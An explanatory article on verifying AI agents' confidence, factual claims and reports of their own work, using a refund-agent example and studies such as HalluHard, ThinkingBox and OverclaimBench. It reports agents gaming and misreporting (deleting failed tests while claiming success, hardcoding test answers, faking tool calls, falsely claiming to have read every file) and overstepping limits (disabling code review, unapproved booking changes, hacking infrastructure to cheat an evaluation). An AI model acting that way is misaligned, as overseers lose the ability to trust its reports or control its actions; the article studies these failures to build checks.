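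Good calibration overall can also hide overconfidence on hard cases. On the easier mathematics set, Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence after training with RLCR's reward was within three points of its accuracy, but it was underconfident by 9 points on easy problems and overconfident by 19 on hard ones. In a few runs, the model apparently treated the 0–100 scale as a 0–10 scale and gave a confidence of 10 to answers it had described as certain in its analysis. This lasted for hundreds of training steps, so it is worth reading some responses as well as tracking the scores.

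### SaySelf and linguistic calibration

RLCR builds on earlier attempts to train stated confidence. In SaySelf, from 2024, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on how often its answers were right, taught it to explain its doubts, and then used reinforcement learning with a Brier-based reward. According to Damani and colleagues, this approach optimizes only calibration, so it can reduce accuracy. They tried to avoid this by applying the Brier penalty only to a model's analysis and confidence, not its answers. Accuracy held at 62% and the calibration error was 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.53. The model's confidence roughly matched how often it was right overall, but barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

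Linguistic calibration extends the aim from numbers to prose. A text is linguistically calibrated if its readers can make accurate forecasts from it. If the refund agent writes that money "will probably arrive by Friday", customers should have about the right expectation after reading it. In 2022, Mielke and colleagues used a probe to estimate the chance that a chatbot's answer was right, and trained the chatbot to word its responses to match that estimate. LACIE, from 2024, rewards a speaker model according to how confident a listener model becomes after reading its answer. LoVeC, a 2026 method, attaches a confidence to each sentence of a long answer and scores that confidence by whether a judge finds the sentence factual.

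### Round numbers and ignored doubts

Stated confidences tend to cluster on a few values, which leaves few distinct levels at which to set a threshold. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested models without special confidence training and found that three values made up 83% of GPT-5.2's stated confidences on MMLU, the most common being 95. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), stated confidences took at most 12 distinct values. To reach 98% accuracy on one task, a system had to reject 40% of cases when it used stated confidences, compared with 28% when it used the probabilities of the digits.

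Models can still cluster their stated confidence on a few values after training. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR used the whole range of confidence on HotpotQA, but *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that RLCR's confidence on mathematics problems clustered on high, single-decimal values such as 0.9. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, standard reinforcement learning improved calibration error and Brier score but worsened AUROC. The models stated few different confidence values during training, so they had little chance to learn which ones worked better. An initial round of fine-tuning doubled the number of values they stated and improved all three measures.

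A model may also fail to act on the confidence it states. The penalty prompts in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), like those described earlier, barely changed how often models abstained. At high penalties, the models would have lost far less if software had made them abstain whenever their stated confidence fell below a threshold.

Confidence does seem to have some influence on what models do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that models' internal confidence helps determine whether they abstain. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that stated confidence is more closely related to whether a model will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is right. All three findings could be true if models abstain below a fairly fixed level of confidence and don't adjust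 that level to the stakes. RLCR's reward depends only on the answer and the stated confidence, so it wouldn't change this.

### Training confidence in agents

Evidence on training agents to state their confidence is still scarce, and it comes from small models on search questions and in simulated environments. Xuan and colleagues, who found that search makes models more confident in wrong answers, trained three search agents with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They worried that under RLCR a right answer with 0% confidence earns no more than a wrong one. Their reward therefore gives every right answer at least one point, which also makes it worth trying answers that are unlikely to be right. Calibration error fell by up to 68%, AUROC rose by up to 17%, and accuracy remained competitive. The improvement carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search. But *Cross-Question Reliable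 Reinforcement Learning* found that models trained with this reward were still overconfident on mathematics problems.

These search agents state their confidence in a final answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) instead trained an agent to forecast at every step whether the whole run would succeed. The agent attempts each task six times, and each attempt's outcome becomes the label for all its steps. The reward for a forecast c is 1 − (c − y)², where y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails.

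In ALFWorld, the simulated household, four versions of this training cut the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter agent from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, without reducing its success rate of about 20%. Much of the improvement came from bringing the agent's average confidence down from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to that low success rate. AUROC over the first three steps rose more modestly, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

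The agent got better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, but not at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, it did improve at this in the first few steps, but not over the whole run. Each version was trained only once, and the comparison of attempts at the same task in ALFWorld used 20 tasks or fewer. A refund agent trained this way might identify difficult requests before starting, but it probably wouldn't notice that it had opened the wrong customer's account.

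## Checking factual claims against sources

Comparing the refund agent's answer with the current policy page will reveal that the agent is relying on an outdated return period, which better calibration won't do. This comparison is a verifier, a check outside the step that produced the claim.

Fact-checking software usually starts by splitting a text into separate claims and deciding which ones need checking. It then retrieves evidence for each claim and judges whether the evidence supports it. Finally, it corrects, removes or flags the claims that fail. A language model performs most of these steps.

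Suppose the refund agent writes the following message (the message and all the facts behind it are invented):

"Sorry about your kettle! You can return it within 30 days (returns page). It has a two-year guarantee (warranty page). Return postage is free for faulty goods (delivery page), and refunds reach your card within five working days (payments page)."

The apology doesn't need checking. The rest contains four claims, and there are four different questions to ask about each.

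| Claim | Does the cited page exist? | Did the agent open it? | Does it support the claim? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns are accepted for 30 days | Yes | No | No | No |
| The kettle has a two-year guarantee | No | No | No | Yes |
| Return postage is free for faulty goods | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refunds arrive within five working days | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The returns page exists but gives a limit of 14 days, so a checker that only tests whether links work would let the first claim through. The agent made up the warranty page, but the manufacturer's manual confirms the guarantee, so that claim should be kept and given a new citation. The delivery page promises free postage, but the shop began charging for it last week and forgot to update the page. The agent got the last claim right from memory and cited a page it hadn't opened, which a checker can only find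 out from the record of the run.

Correcting the text may not be enough. If the customer has had the kettle for 20 days, changing "30 days" to "14 days" leaves a message that offers a return the policy doesn't allow. The agent has to decide again whether to offer the return, using the 14-day limit.

### FActScore and SAFE

This procedure comes from research on grading long answers. A biography might contain 30 statements, so grading the whole text as right or wrong loses most of the information. In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each make one claim, and checks them against a source such as Wikipedia:

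score = supported claims / all claims

A biography with 24 supported claims out of 30 scores 80%. The score covers only the claims in the biography, so a model can raise its score by leaving out uncertain ones.

SAFE (2024) checks claims using web search instead of a fixed source. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. A model extracts self-contained claims and runs five searches for each, basing each new query on the earlier results. It then judges whether the results support the claim. However, SAFE uses only the short snippets on the results page. In one case it rejected a correct claim about leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, because the snippets described the cited review article only in general terms. A judge with access to the full article found the relevant passage.

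Leading models now make few mistakes on the questions these methods were built for. In 2025, OpenAI measured gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate on FActScore's prompts at 3.7% without web browsing and 1.0% with it. On HalluHard, the same model averaged 65% without search. FActScore's prompts mostly concern well-documented topics, while HalluHard's require specialist detail and a citation for every factual claim, so a team can't infer much about its own agent from either benchmark.

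### Judges that read the whole source

The judge that Fan and colleagues built for HalluHard can open the documents it finds, including PDFs. For each claim, a model plans a search and retrieves five results. It can repeat this up to five times but stops once it rates the evidence as sufficient. The software then selects the passages closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. The model first checks whether the cited source exists as described and then whether it supports the claim. If it can't reach a verdict, another model with its own search tool takes over.

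To test the judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took around ten hours. The table shows how often each automatic judge agreed with the labels the students settled on, and how often the students agreed with each other.

| Comparison | Source exists | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
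| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three judges were better at checking whether a source exists than whether it supports the claim. The three-point gap between HalluHard's judge and the OpenAI model amounts to about four claims, so it could be due to chance. HalluHard's judge had a clearer advantage in cost, which was about a third of the OpenAI model's. It cost roughly one cent per answer in search fees, plus the charge for GPT-5 mini, which does the judging.

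In a second test, a person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions on legal claims. The reviewer agreed with 94% of the decisions about whether the source existed and 86% of the decisions about whether it supported the claim. The reviewer was asked whether the judge was right, which may have made agreement more likely than if they had labelled the claims from scratch.

Checking is simpler when the sources are already known. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers, so the judge only has to compare the answer with those documents. The company Vectara has published a leaderboard of such comparisons since 2023, using its own detection model. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge, a language model that Vectara developed because of limitations in existing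 detectors. FaithJudge judges answers using examples of hallucinations that people have labelled, which Vectara reports substantially improve the judging. This kind of check can't detect problems in the documents themselves, so an accurate summary of an outdated refund policy would pass.

### How each stage fails

Splitting an answer into separate claims can change what a claim means. "You can return unopened kettles within 30 days" might become "You can return kettles within 30 days", which is false for opened kettles. Fan and colleagues don't split code, because a function the model defined earlier in its answer would look invented if the judge saw only the line that uses it.

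On ordinary text, the extractor did well. It found 128 claims in the ten test answers, missed none that the students had found and wrongly included only one. But it extracts only claims that have a citation, so a model that cites nothing would go unchecked. Anyone using this method should treat a factual sentence without a citation as having failed the check.

Retrieval can miss evidence. HalluHard's judge found a 2003 appeals court opinion online but couldn't confirm where it appeared in the printed law reports, so it marked the citation as false. The human reviewer confirmed that the citation was correct. Separating "contradicted by the source" from "not found" would make such cases easier to handle, since a failed search is much weaker evidence of an error than a contradiction.

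The evidence may also be wrong. Web pages go out of date and repeat errors from other pages, so three pages that agree may share the same mistake. A team can limit the search to sources it trusts. For example, HalluHard's instructions for legal claims tell the judge to prefer official court websites and collections of laws. For the refund agent, the trusted sources might be the current policy and the order database.

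Finally, the judge may accept a passage as support when it is only related to the claim. In HalluHard, the judge accepted a legal claim that cited a trademark case about the name "Fish-Fri" for a general rule on when puns count as descriptive. The court had treated that spelling as descriptive but hadn't set out the rule. The judge can also be too strict. It rejected a claim about a psychology book because the book didn't contain the sample classroom questions that the model had added as illustrations.

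*Calling the AI bluff* tested how easily current models mistake related information for the fact they were asked to find. Earn Honest Dollar, a marketplace where AI agents buy services from one another, ran the test on 27 September 2026. It gave 16 models 42 pairs of web pages that differed in one row, so that only one page in each pair contained the requested fact. Both pages contained a decoy, such as an old price when the task was to find the current one, or a fact-checker's name when the task was to find the author's.

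Without a warning against guessing, the models invented a value for a missing fact 71% of the time. Telling them not to guess, and to leave the field empty if the value wasn't on the page, reduced this to 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 30 invented values on 36 pages to six, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 14 to one. Each model ran only once, so small differences between them mean little. The published scores cover only pages where the fact was missing, so a team using this instruction would need to count how often the models leave out facts that are on the page.

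The models in this test extracted facts and didn't judge claims, but a judge does much the same task when it checks a page for a figure. Running even the most expensive model on all 84 pages cost only about 17 cents, so a team could easily build a similar test for its own judge. For the refund agent, the team could take real policy pages and delete the relevant rule from half of them, leaving the similar rules in place.

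### What HalluHard found

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, academic research and medicine, and 200 in programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools, and the rest are modelled on past California bar exams. The research questions are based on papers published up to 2023, half of them widely cited and half obscure. The medical questions draw on clinical guidelines. The programming questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

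After each of a model's first two answers, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each of the first three subjects and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per model and subject. For programming, they used all 200 conversations and judged each answer as a whole, failing any that contained an invented package, import or function.

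In the other subjects, a claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support it. A single wrong detail in a citation is enough, and the judge once rejected a reference because the last page number was off by one. The figures below are therefore higher than the share of false claims.

Without search, average rates ranged from 54% for GPT-5.2 in thinking mode to 85% for GPT-5 nano. The researchers also tested two models with search.

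| Subject | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | With search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered the hallucination rate by at least 11 points in six of the eight comparisons. It raised the rate slightly for GPT-5.2 in law and for Opus in programming, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance. Most of the increase for Opus came from Elixir, where search halved GPT-5.2's rate. These results show that search can fail to help, but not that it makes hallucination worse in any subject. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may use search better.

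### Real sources that don't support the claim

Search mostly eliminated invented references. On the research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Opus. But a model can find a real paper and still misreport it. One model, for example, cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time.

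HalluHard's published rates allow a rough estimate of how often a claim cites a real source that doesn't support it. The judge is instructed to count a claim as unsupported whenever its reference fails, so the estimate is the rate of unsupported claims minus the rate of reference failures.

| Model | Search | Faulty reference | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | No | 28% | 46% |
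| GPT-5.2 thinking | Yes | 6% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 39% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7% | 23% |

For GPT-5.2, search removed most of the faulty references but left this second problem almost unchanged. About half of the model's claims still failed, so a team that checked only whether the cited papers existed would have wrongly thought the model was nearly reliable.

Fan and colleagues think the difference between the models may come from what they cite. GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results. Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages, which it could read. If this is right, some of Claude's advantage comes from choosing more accessible sources, and giving an agent a tool that reads PDFs might help more than a better search engine would.

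Mistakes also carried over between answers. The error rate rose as conversations went on in law, research and medicine, but fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions there were narrower. On the research questions, between 4% and 20% of the faulty references in a model's first answer appeared again later, so it makes sense to check each answer before it becomes part of the input for the next one.

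More reasoning didn't reliably reduce errors. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 46% with no reasoning to 29% at low effort, rose to 34% at medium and fell to 26% at high. Opus's rate stayed around 45% at every setting, although it cited almost 50% more sources at high effort than at low. Longer answers with more citations give a model more chances to be wrong.

Retrieval may matter most for questions about real but obscure subjects. In a smaller experiment, researchers asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and papers and others about invented ones. The models often declined the questions about invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones, perhaps because they had seen just enough about a real item to attempt an answer. An agent that searches only when it recognizes a gap in its knowledge could miss many of these cases.

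### Retrieval in legal products

Commercial legal research tools can search curated databases of cases and laws instead of the open web. Magesh and colleagues, whose questions HalluHard reuses, tested such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and published the results in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, though some of the marketing had described retrieval as a way to eliminate hallucinations.

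Those figures are too old to describe the current products. HalluHard doesn't provide newer figures for them, because it tests general models with ordinary web search and counts individual claims, while the earlier study counted whole answers. About a third of the legal claims in HalluHard still failed with search, which suggests that retrieval alone hasn't solved the problem. A law firm choosing a product would need a recent test on the kinds of questions it handles, with someone reading the cited cases.

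### Whether to check every claim

One reason to check every claim is that small error rates add up in a long answer. The ten answers in HalluHard's human test contained about 12 claims each. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 46% of such answers would contain at least one mistake. Checking only the claims with low confidence scores would also miss wrong claims with high scores.

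The case against is mostly about false alarms, because the computation is cheap. Suppose the refund agent sends 1,000 messages with four claims each, and 100 of the 4,000 claims are false. A judge that is right 88% of the time, on true and false claims alike, would flag 88 of the false claims along with 468 true ones. If a person reviews every flag for $8, the total is $4,448, and most of it goes on claims that were right. (All these figures are invented, although 88% is close to the agreement that HalluHard's judge achieved.)

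Suppose the shop checks only the claim in each message that decides whether the customer gets a refund, and that 80 of the 100 false claims are of this kind. The judge would flag about 70 of them, along with 110 true claims, and the reviews would cost about $1,450. Checking the other 3,000 claims as well would catch about 18 more mistakes for an extra $3,000, or roughly $170 each. The extra checks would be worthwhile if each mistake cost the shop $200, but probably not if it only gave a customer the wrong delivery time.

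The shop could still run cheaper checks on the remaining claims, using ordinary software without a model to test whether every cited page exists and whether the agent opened it. It could also remove unsupported minor claims automatically instead of sending them to a person. At 88% accuracy this would delete some true statements, but a customer can manage without a sentence about the guarantee. In a legal filing or a medical answer, where a false claim can do serious harm and omitting a true one may too, a person should review every flagged claim.

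## Checking what an agent did against what it reports

The refund agent also makes claims about its own actions, such as "I've refunded your kettle", which can't be checked against a policy page. The message is weak evidence that the refund went through, because the agent is likely to end by reporting success either way. If graders in training see only that message, a convincing false report earns the same reward as doing the work.

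Suppose an agent tells a customer that it has refunded $60 for a kettle. It found the right order, sent the payment command and got back "success", but the shop's list of completed payments has no entry for the refund. The payment service returns "success" as soon as it accepts a request, and the bank later rejected this one because the customer had closed the account.

| Evidence | What it contains | What the shop can conclude |
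|---|---|---|
| Closing message | "I've refunded the $60" | The agent reported a refund |
| Record of the run | A payment command for the right order and amount | The agent tried to pay |
| Receipt from the payment service | "Success" and a request number | The service accepted the request |
| Ledger | No entry | The customer hasn't been paid |

A shop that relied on any of the first three would count this run as a success. The agent didn't overclaim, because nothing in the record of its run contradicts the message. It still made a confident error, which it could have avoided by writing that it had requested the refund.

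### The final state

The strongest check is to ignore the agent's message and look at the database or files after the run. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent replies that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty.

ThinkingBox is test software that catches such cases. Each task starts from a known set of records, which the agent can change only through the tools it is given. Another model plays the customer and supplies details when the agent asks. After the run, ordinary software compares the records with the expected result. It doesn't require a particular order of tool calls, since an agent may reasonably look up the support ticket before the booking or repeat a failed search. A few tasks also have requirements for what the agent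 says, such as telling the traveller that a quiet room isn't guaranteed. A model checks those by answering a narrow yes-or-no question.

Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reports on 12 models' attempts at a benchmark of 507 tasks from five invented businesses, including a retailer, a travel company and a car insurer. Each model attempted every task 20 times, with a fresh copy of the records each time. Of the 121,680 attempts, 79,853 failed. In 67% of the failures, the agent had called a tool that changes records, its last tool result contained no error, and its closing message signalled that the work was complete.

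That makes about 54,000 failed runs that looked finished. Even if every successful run also looked finished, at least 56% of the finished-looking runs had failed. The share is probably lower for the best models, because these 12 models failed about two-thirds of their attempts on average, while Claude Opus 5.5 failed about one-third.

Not all of these failures were false reports. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asked about a ticket for a missing parcel and got an accurate answer. The run failed because the agent did not also put the ticket on hold, as company policy required. In another run, an agent got an error when it tried to change an employee's access rights, then falsely told the employee that it had updated them. A check of the final state catches both kinds of failure.

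Checking what an agent did can also catch a forbidden action that the agent reports accurately. In one task, a traveller wants to switch a $1,450 booking to a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller it was done.

Microsoft then trained the same model on 187 tasks from outside the benchmark, giving it 1 point for each attempt that passed the check and 0 for each that failed. Average success on the benchmark rose from 52% to 61%, and the number of tasks the model passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. The number it passed at least once fell from 453 to 446, so the training made the model more consistent without widening the range of tasks it could do.

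### Tests the agent can't edit

For software, a team can check the final state by running tests, which are small programs that run the new code and compare its results with the expected ones. But a coding agent can often edit the tests as well as the code.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. In 14.7% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent weakened or bypassed a check on its work without permission. One agent switched off the rule requiring someone to review its code, merged the code into the main version and switched the rule back on. Zhang (2026), the study's main author, describes an agent that deleted a test it had failed to convert and reported that it had converted the tests.

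A team can prevent this kind of tampering by running the final tests on a separate copy of the code, with test files that the agent can't change. The agent may still exploit any tests that it can read. The Brief's *Do coding agents actually work or just trick the tests?* (2026) summarizes SpecBench, a set of 30 programming tasks that range from small file readers to operating system kernels. Leading models passed nearly all the visible tests but consistently failed hidden ones that simulated real use. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table that stored the answers to the test cases. The final tests should therefore include some that the agent has never seen.

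### Receipts from tools

A tool receipt is the tool's own record of a call, with its inputs, time, result and request number. It is weaker evidence than the ledger but is available sooner. If the refund agent gets no reply to a payment command, the shop can use the request number to ask the payment service what happened. If the agent has to try again, it can send the same number so that a service designed to detect repeated requests doesn't pay twice.

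Receipts would expose many of the failures in ThinkingBox. Averaged across models, Li and colleagues attribute 80% of failures mainly to agents that didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup. Some carried on as if the action had worked. Ordinary software could block a message that reports success while an error is unresolved.

The receipts must come from the tool or the software around the agent, because an agent can write false ones. In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 records from that incident.

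### Comparing the report with the record

Some work leaves no trace in a database. Reading a document doesn't change it, so if an agent reports that it has read 240 documents, a team has to check that report against the record of the run.

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to compare what agents did with what they reported. It has five file-review tasks: a security audit, a review of cloud infrastructure, a release check on payment software, a review of mathematical proofs and the planning of a software team's work. The file collections contain between 100 and 519 files, and each collection is small enough for the main models to process at once. The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off.

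They tested 12 models, eight in their makers' own coding software and four open-weight models in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. The prompts asked the agents to explain the scope of their review and didn't encourage them to hide anything.

Ordinary software determined which files the agent had opened. The standard was lenient: a file counted as opened if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else. For incomplete reviews, a model then compared the agent's report with the list of opened files and labeled whether the agent admitted the gap, did not mention it, or falsely claimed to have read everything. The researchers call the last two misleading.

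Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading. The last three columns of the table are shares of each model's incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed to be complete | Left out the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
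| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

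In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports misled more subtly, by omission. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 modules of a program, but did not mention that it had left 85 of them unopened. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, honestly told the user that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

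Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed everything missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The difference came from what the agents had read, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 2% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, at 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete and could ask for the rest.

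### What subagents changed

Some agents delegate part of their work to subagents, which are further copies of a model that report back. In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation for six Claude and GPT models.

| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
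| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all reviews | 46% | 31% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. Requiring subagents made the reviews more thorough and made misleading reports less common overall. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent was even less likely to disclose that. This may be because the main agent doesn't know what its subagents skipped, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

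### What OverclaimBench can't show

The study can't show whether the agents meant to deceive anyone, because its definition of overclaiming deliberately excludes intent and depends only on whether the report matches the record. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could produce the behaviour, but they tested neither. Graders may have rewarded convincing summaries of work that the agent hadn't done. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been easy enough that agents always did what they reported, so they never learned to distinguish finishing from claiming to finish.

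The rates also apply only to demanding reviews. The researchers chose large collections because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. When they had the judging model repeat its decisions eight times, it gave the same label every time for 91% of incomplete runs, but those labels could still be wrong.

### Why real sessions gave a much lower figure

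An agent oversells when it gives the user a materially better impression of the work than the evidence supports. Transluce found severe overselling in about 2% of SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. The 2% rate seems hard to reconcile with OverclaimBench's 80%.

Much of the gap comes from what the two figures measure. OverclaimBench's 80% is the share of incomplete reviews that had misleading reports, and the share across all its runs was 55%. Transluce's 2% includes only cases that were flagrant or had serious consequences, such as inventing a record of the user's decisions or deploying untested code under a false report. Wrongly reporting a visible menu link as "verified working" wouldn't qualify. When Transluce included milder cases, it found overselling in 34.7% of SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of its own sessions.

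The tasks and models also differed. OverclaimBench consists of long, tedious reviews, whereas real sessions include small changes that an agent can easily finish. Most of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than the Claude models in OverclaimBench.

Transluce's method probably missed some cases as well. OverclaimBench's software can list every unopened file, but Transluce had a model read whole sessions and found that omissions were hard to detect. Transluce also told the model not to call a case severe without strong evidence. But a single misleading claim was enough to flag a long session, even if the agent corrected it later.

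A team that wants to know how often its users receive a false report should therefore start by measuring the equivalent of the 35% figure in its own sessions. The 2% figure is closer to the rate of serious incidents, and the 80% figure is a reason to be wary of reports on long reviews that the agent didn't finish.

### Confessions

Developers can also train a model to report its shortcomings separately from its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model first answers as usual, then responds to a second prompt with a confession, a report on whether it followed its instructions and whether it cut corners. According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the confession also covers what the model was unsure about.

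Training rewards the confession only for honesty and leaves the reward for the answer unchanged. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the OpenAI researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line. A model that cheated gets a reward for reporting itself and keeps the reward it got by cheating, so it has less incentive to hide anything.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. Its failure rate among only the cases where it broke its instructions would be higher. As a hypothetical example, if it broke its instructions in 20% of cases, it failed to confess in 22% of those.

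OpenAI reports that most mistaken confessions came from honest confusion. This suggests that the model was usually not trying to deceive, but it also means that confessions can miss errors the model hasn't noticed. The refund agent had seen only "success", so its confession would not have mentioned that the bank rejected the payment.

*Spilling the Beans*, a paper on a related method, trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. The models then also became more willing to admit hidden objectives in agent tasks designed to test them, which suggests that the habit of admitting mistakes can spread to other situations.

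Training models to be honest in their main answer has been less clearly successful. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet in OverclaimBench 94% of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. OverclaimBench didn't include a request for a separate confession, so it's unclear whether these models would have admitted the gaps in one. A team could test this with its own agent by asking it after each run which files it hadn't opened and comparing the answer with the record.

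### When the checks fail

A check catches only the kinds of errors it was written to detect. If the shop's software looks only for a payment to the right customer, it will miss a second payment to someone else. Comparing the whole database with the expected result would catch the second payment, but may still miss that the agent broke an instruction about the message. In one set of tasks in *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, 51% of failed runs passed the checks on the records but failed a check on whether the agent had followed its instructions.

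The check is therefore worth testing before the shop relies on it. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) did this with five programming problems. The known correct solutions all passed, and runs that changed nothing all failed. The shop could test its check on a correct refund, a run that does nothing, and a refund of the wrong amount. It should also allow for delays, because a check made one minute after the payment command would flag genuine refunds that hadn't reached the ledger yet.

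Even a perfect comparison of an agent's reports with the records misses wrong actions that the agent reports accurately. Suppose, with invented figures, that the refund agent gets 100 of 1,000 requests wrong. In 30 cases it reports a refund that never reaches the ledger, in 10 it pays a different amount from the one it reports, and in 60 it pays exactly what it reports to customers who weren't entitled to a refund. Comparing every message with the ledger catches the first 40 mistakes. If each mistake would cost $200 and a person can fix a flagged one for $8, the check saves $7,680. The other 60 still cost $12,000. Catching them requires checking each refund against the refund policy and the order.

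Some tasks have no final state that software can check. For example, tests can run a program, but they can't easily measure how hard its code will be to maintain. METR (2025) had people read a sample of agents' code changes and judge whether a project could accept them without substantial extra work, then compared those judgements with the test results.

Research is even harder to check, because there is usually no known answer to compare the result with. A team can still automate some checks of an agent's research report, such as whether the agent ran the experiments it describes and whether the figures match the experiments' output. A person or a second model has to judge whether the conclusions follow from the results.

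A complete record doesn't guarantee careful work either. In the proof review, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a proof with a faulty step and asked it to approve the proof. In some runs, the model restated the step in its correct form without mentioning the change, then certified that it had checked the argument line by line. The record would show that the model had read the file, but not whether it had checked each line.

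## Using a second model as a verifier

Sometimes the shop has nothing to check the refund agent's decision against. Suppose a customer sends a photo of a kettle with a cracked lid, and the policy covers manufacturing faults but not misuse. No database records what cracked the lid. If people can't review every case like this, the shop can have a second model judge the agent's decision. This judge has less evidence than one that checks citations against a source document, because it has only the photo, the policy and its own training.

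The verifier can be the same model rereading its work, the same model in a fresh session, or a different model. Several models can also vote or debate.

### The arithmetic of one and two verifiers

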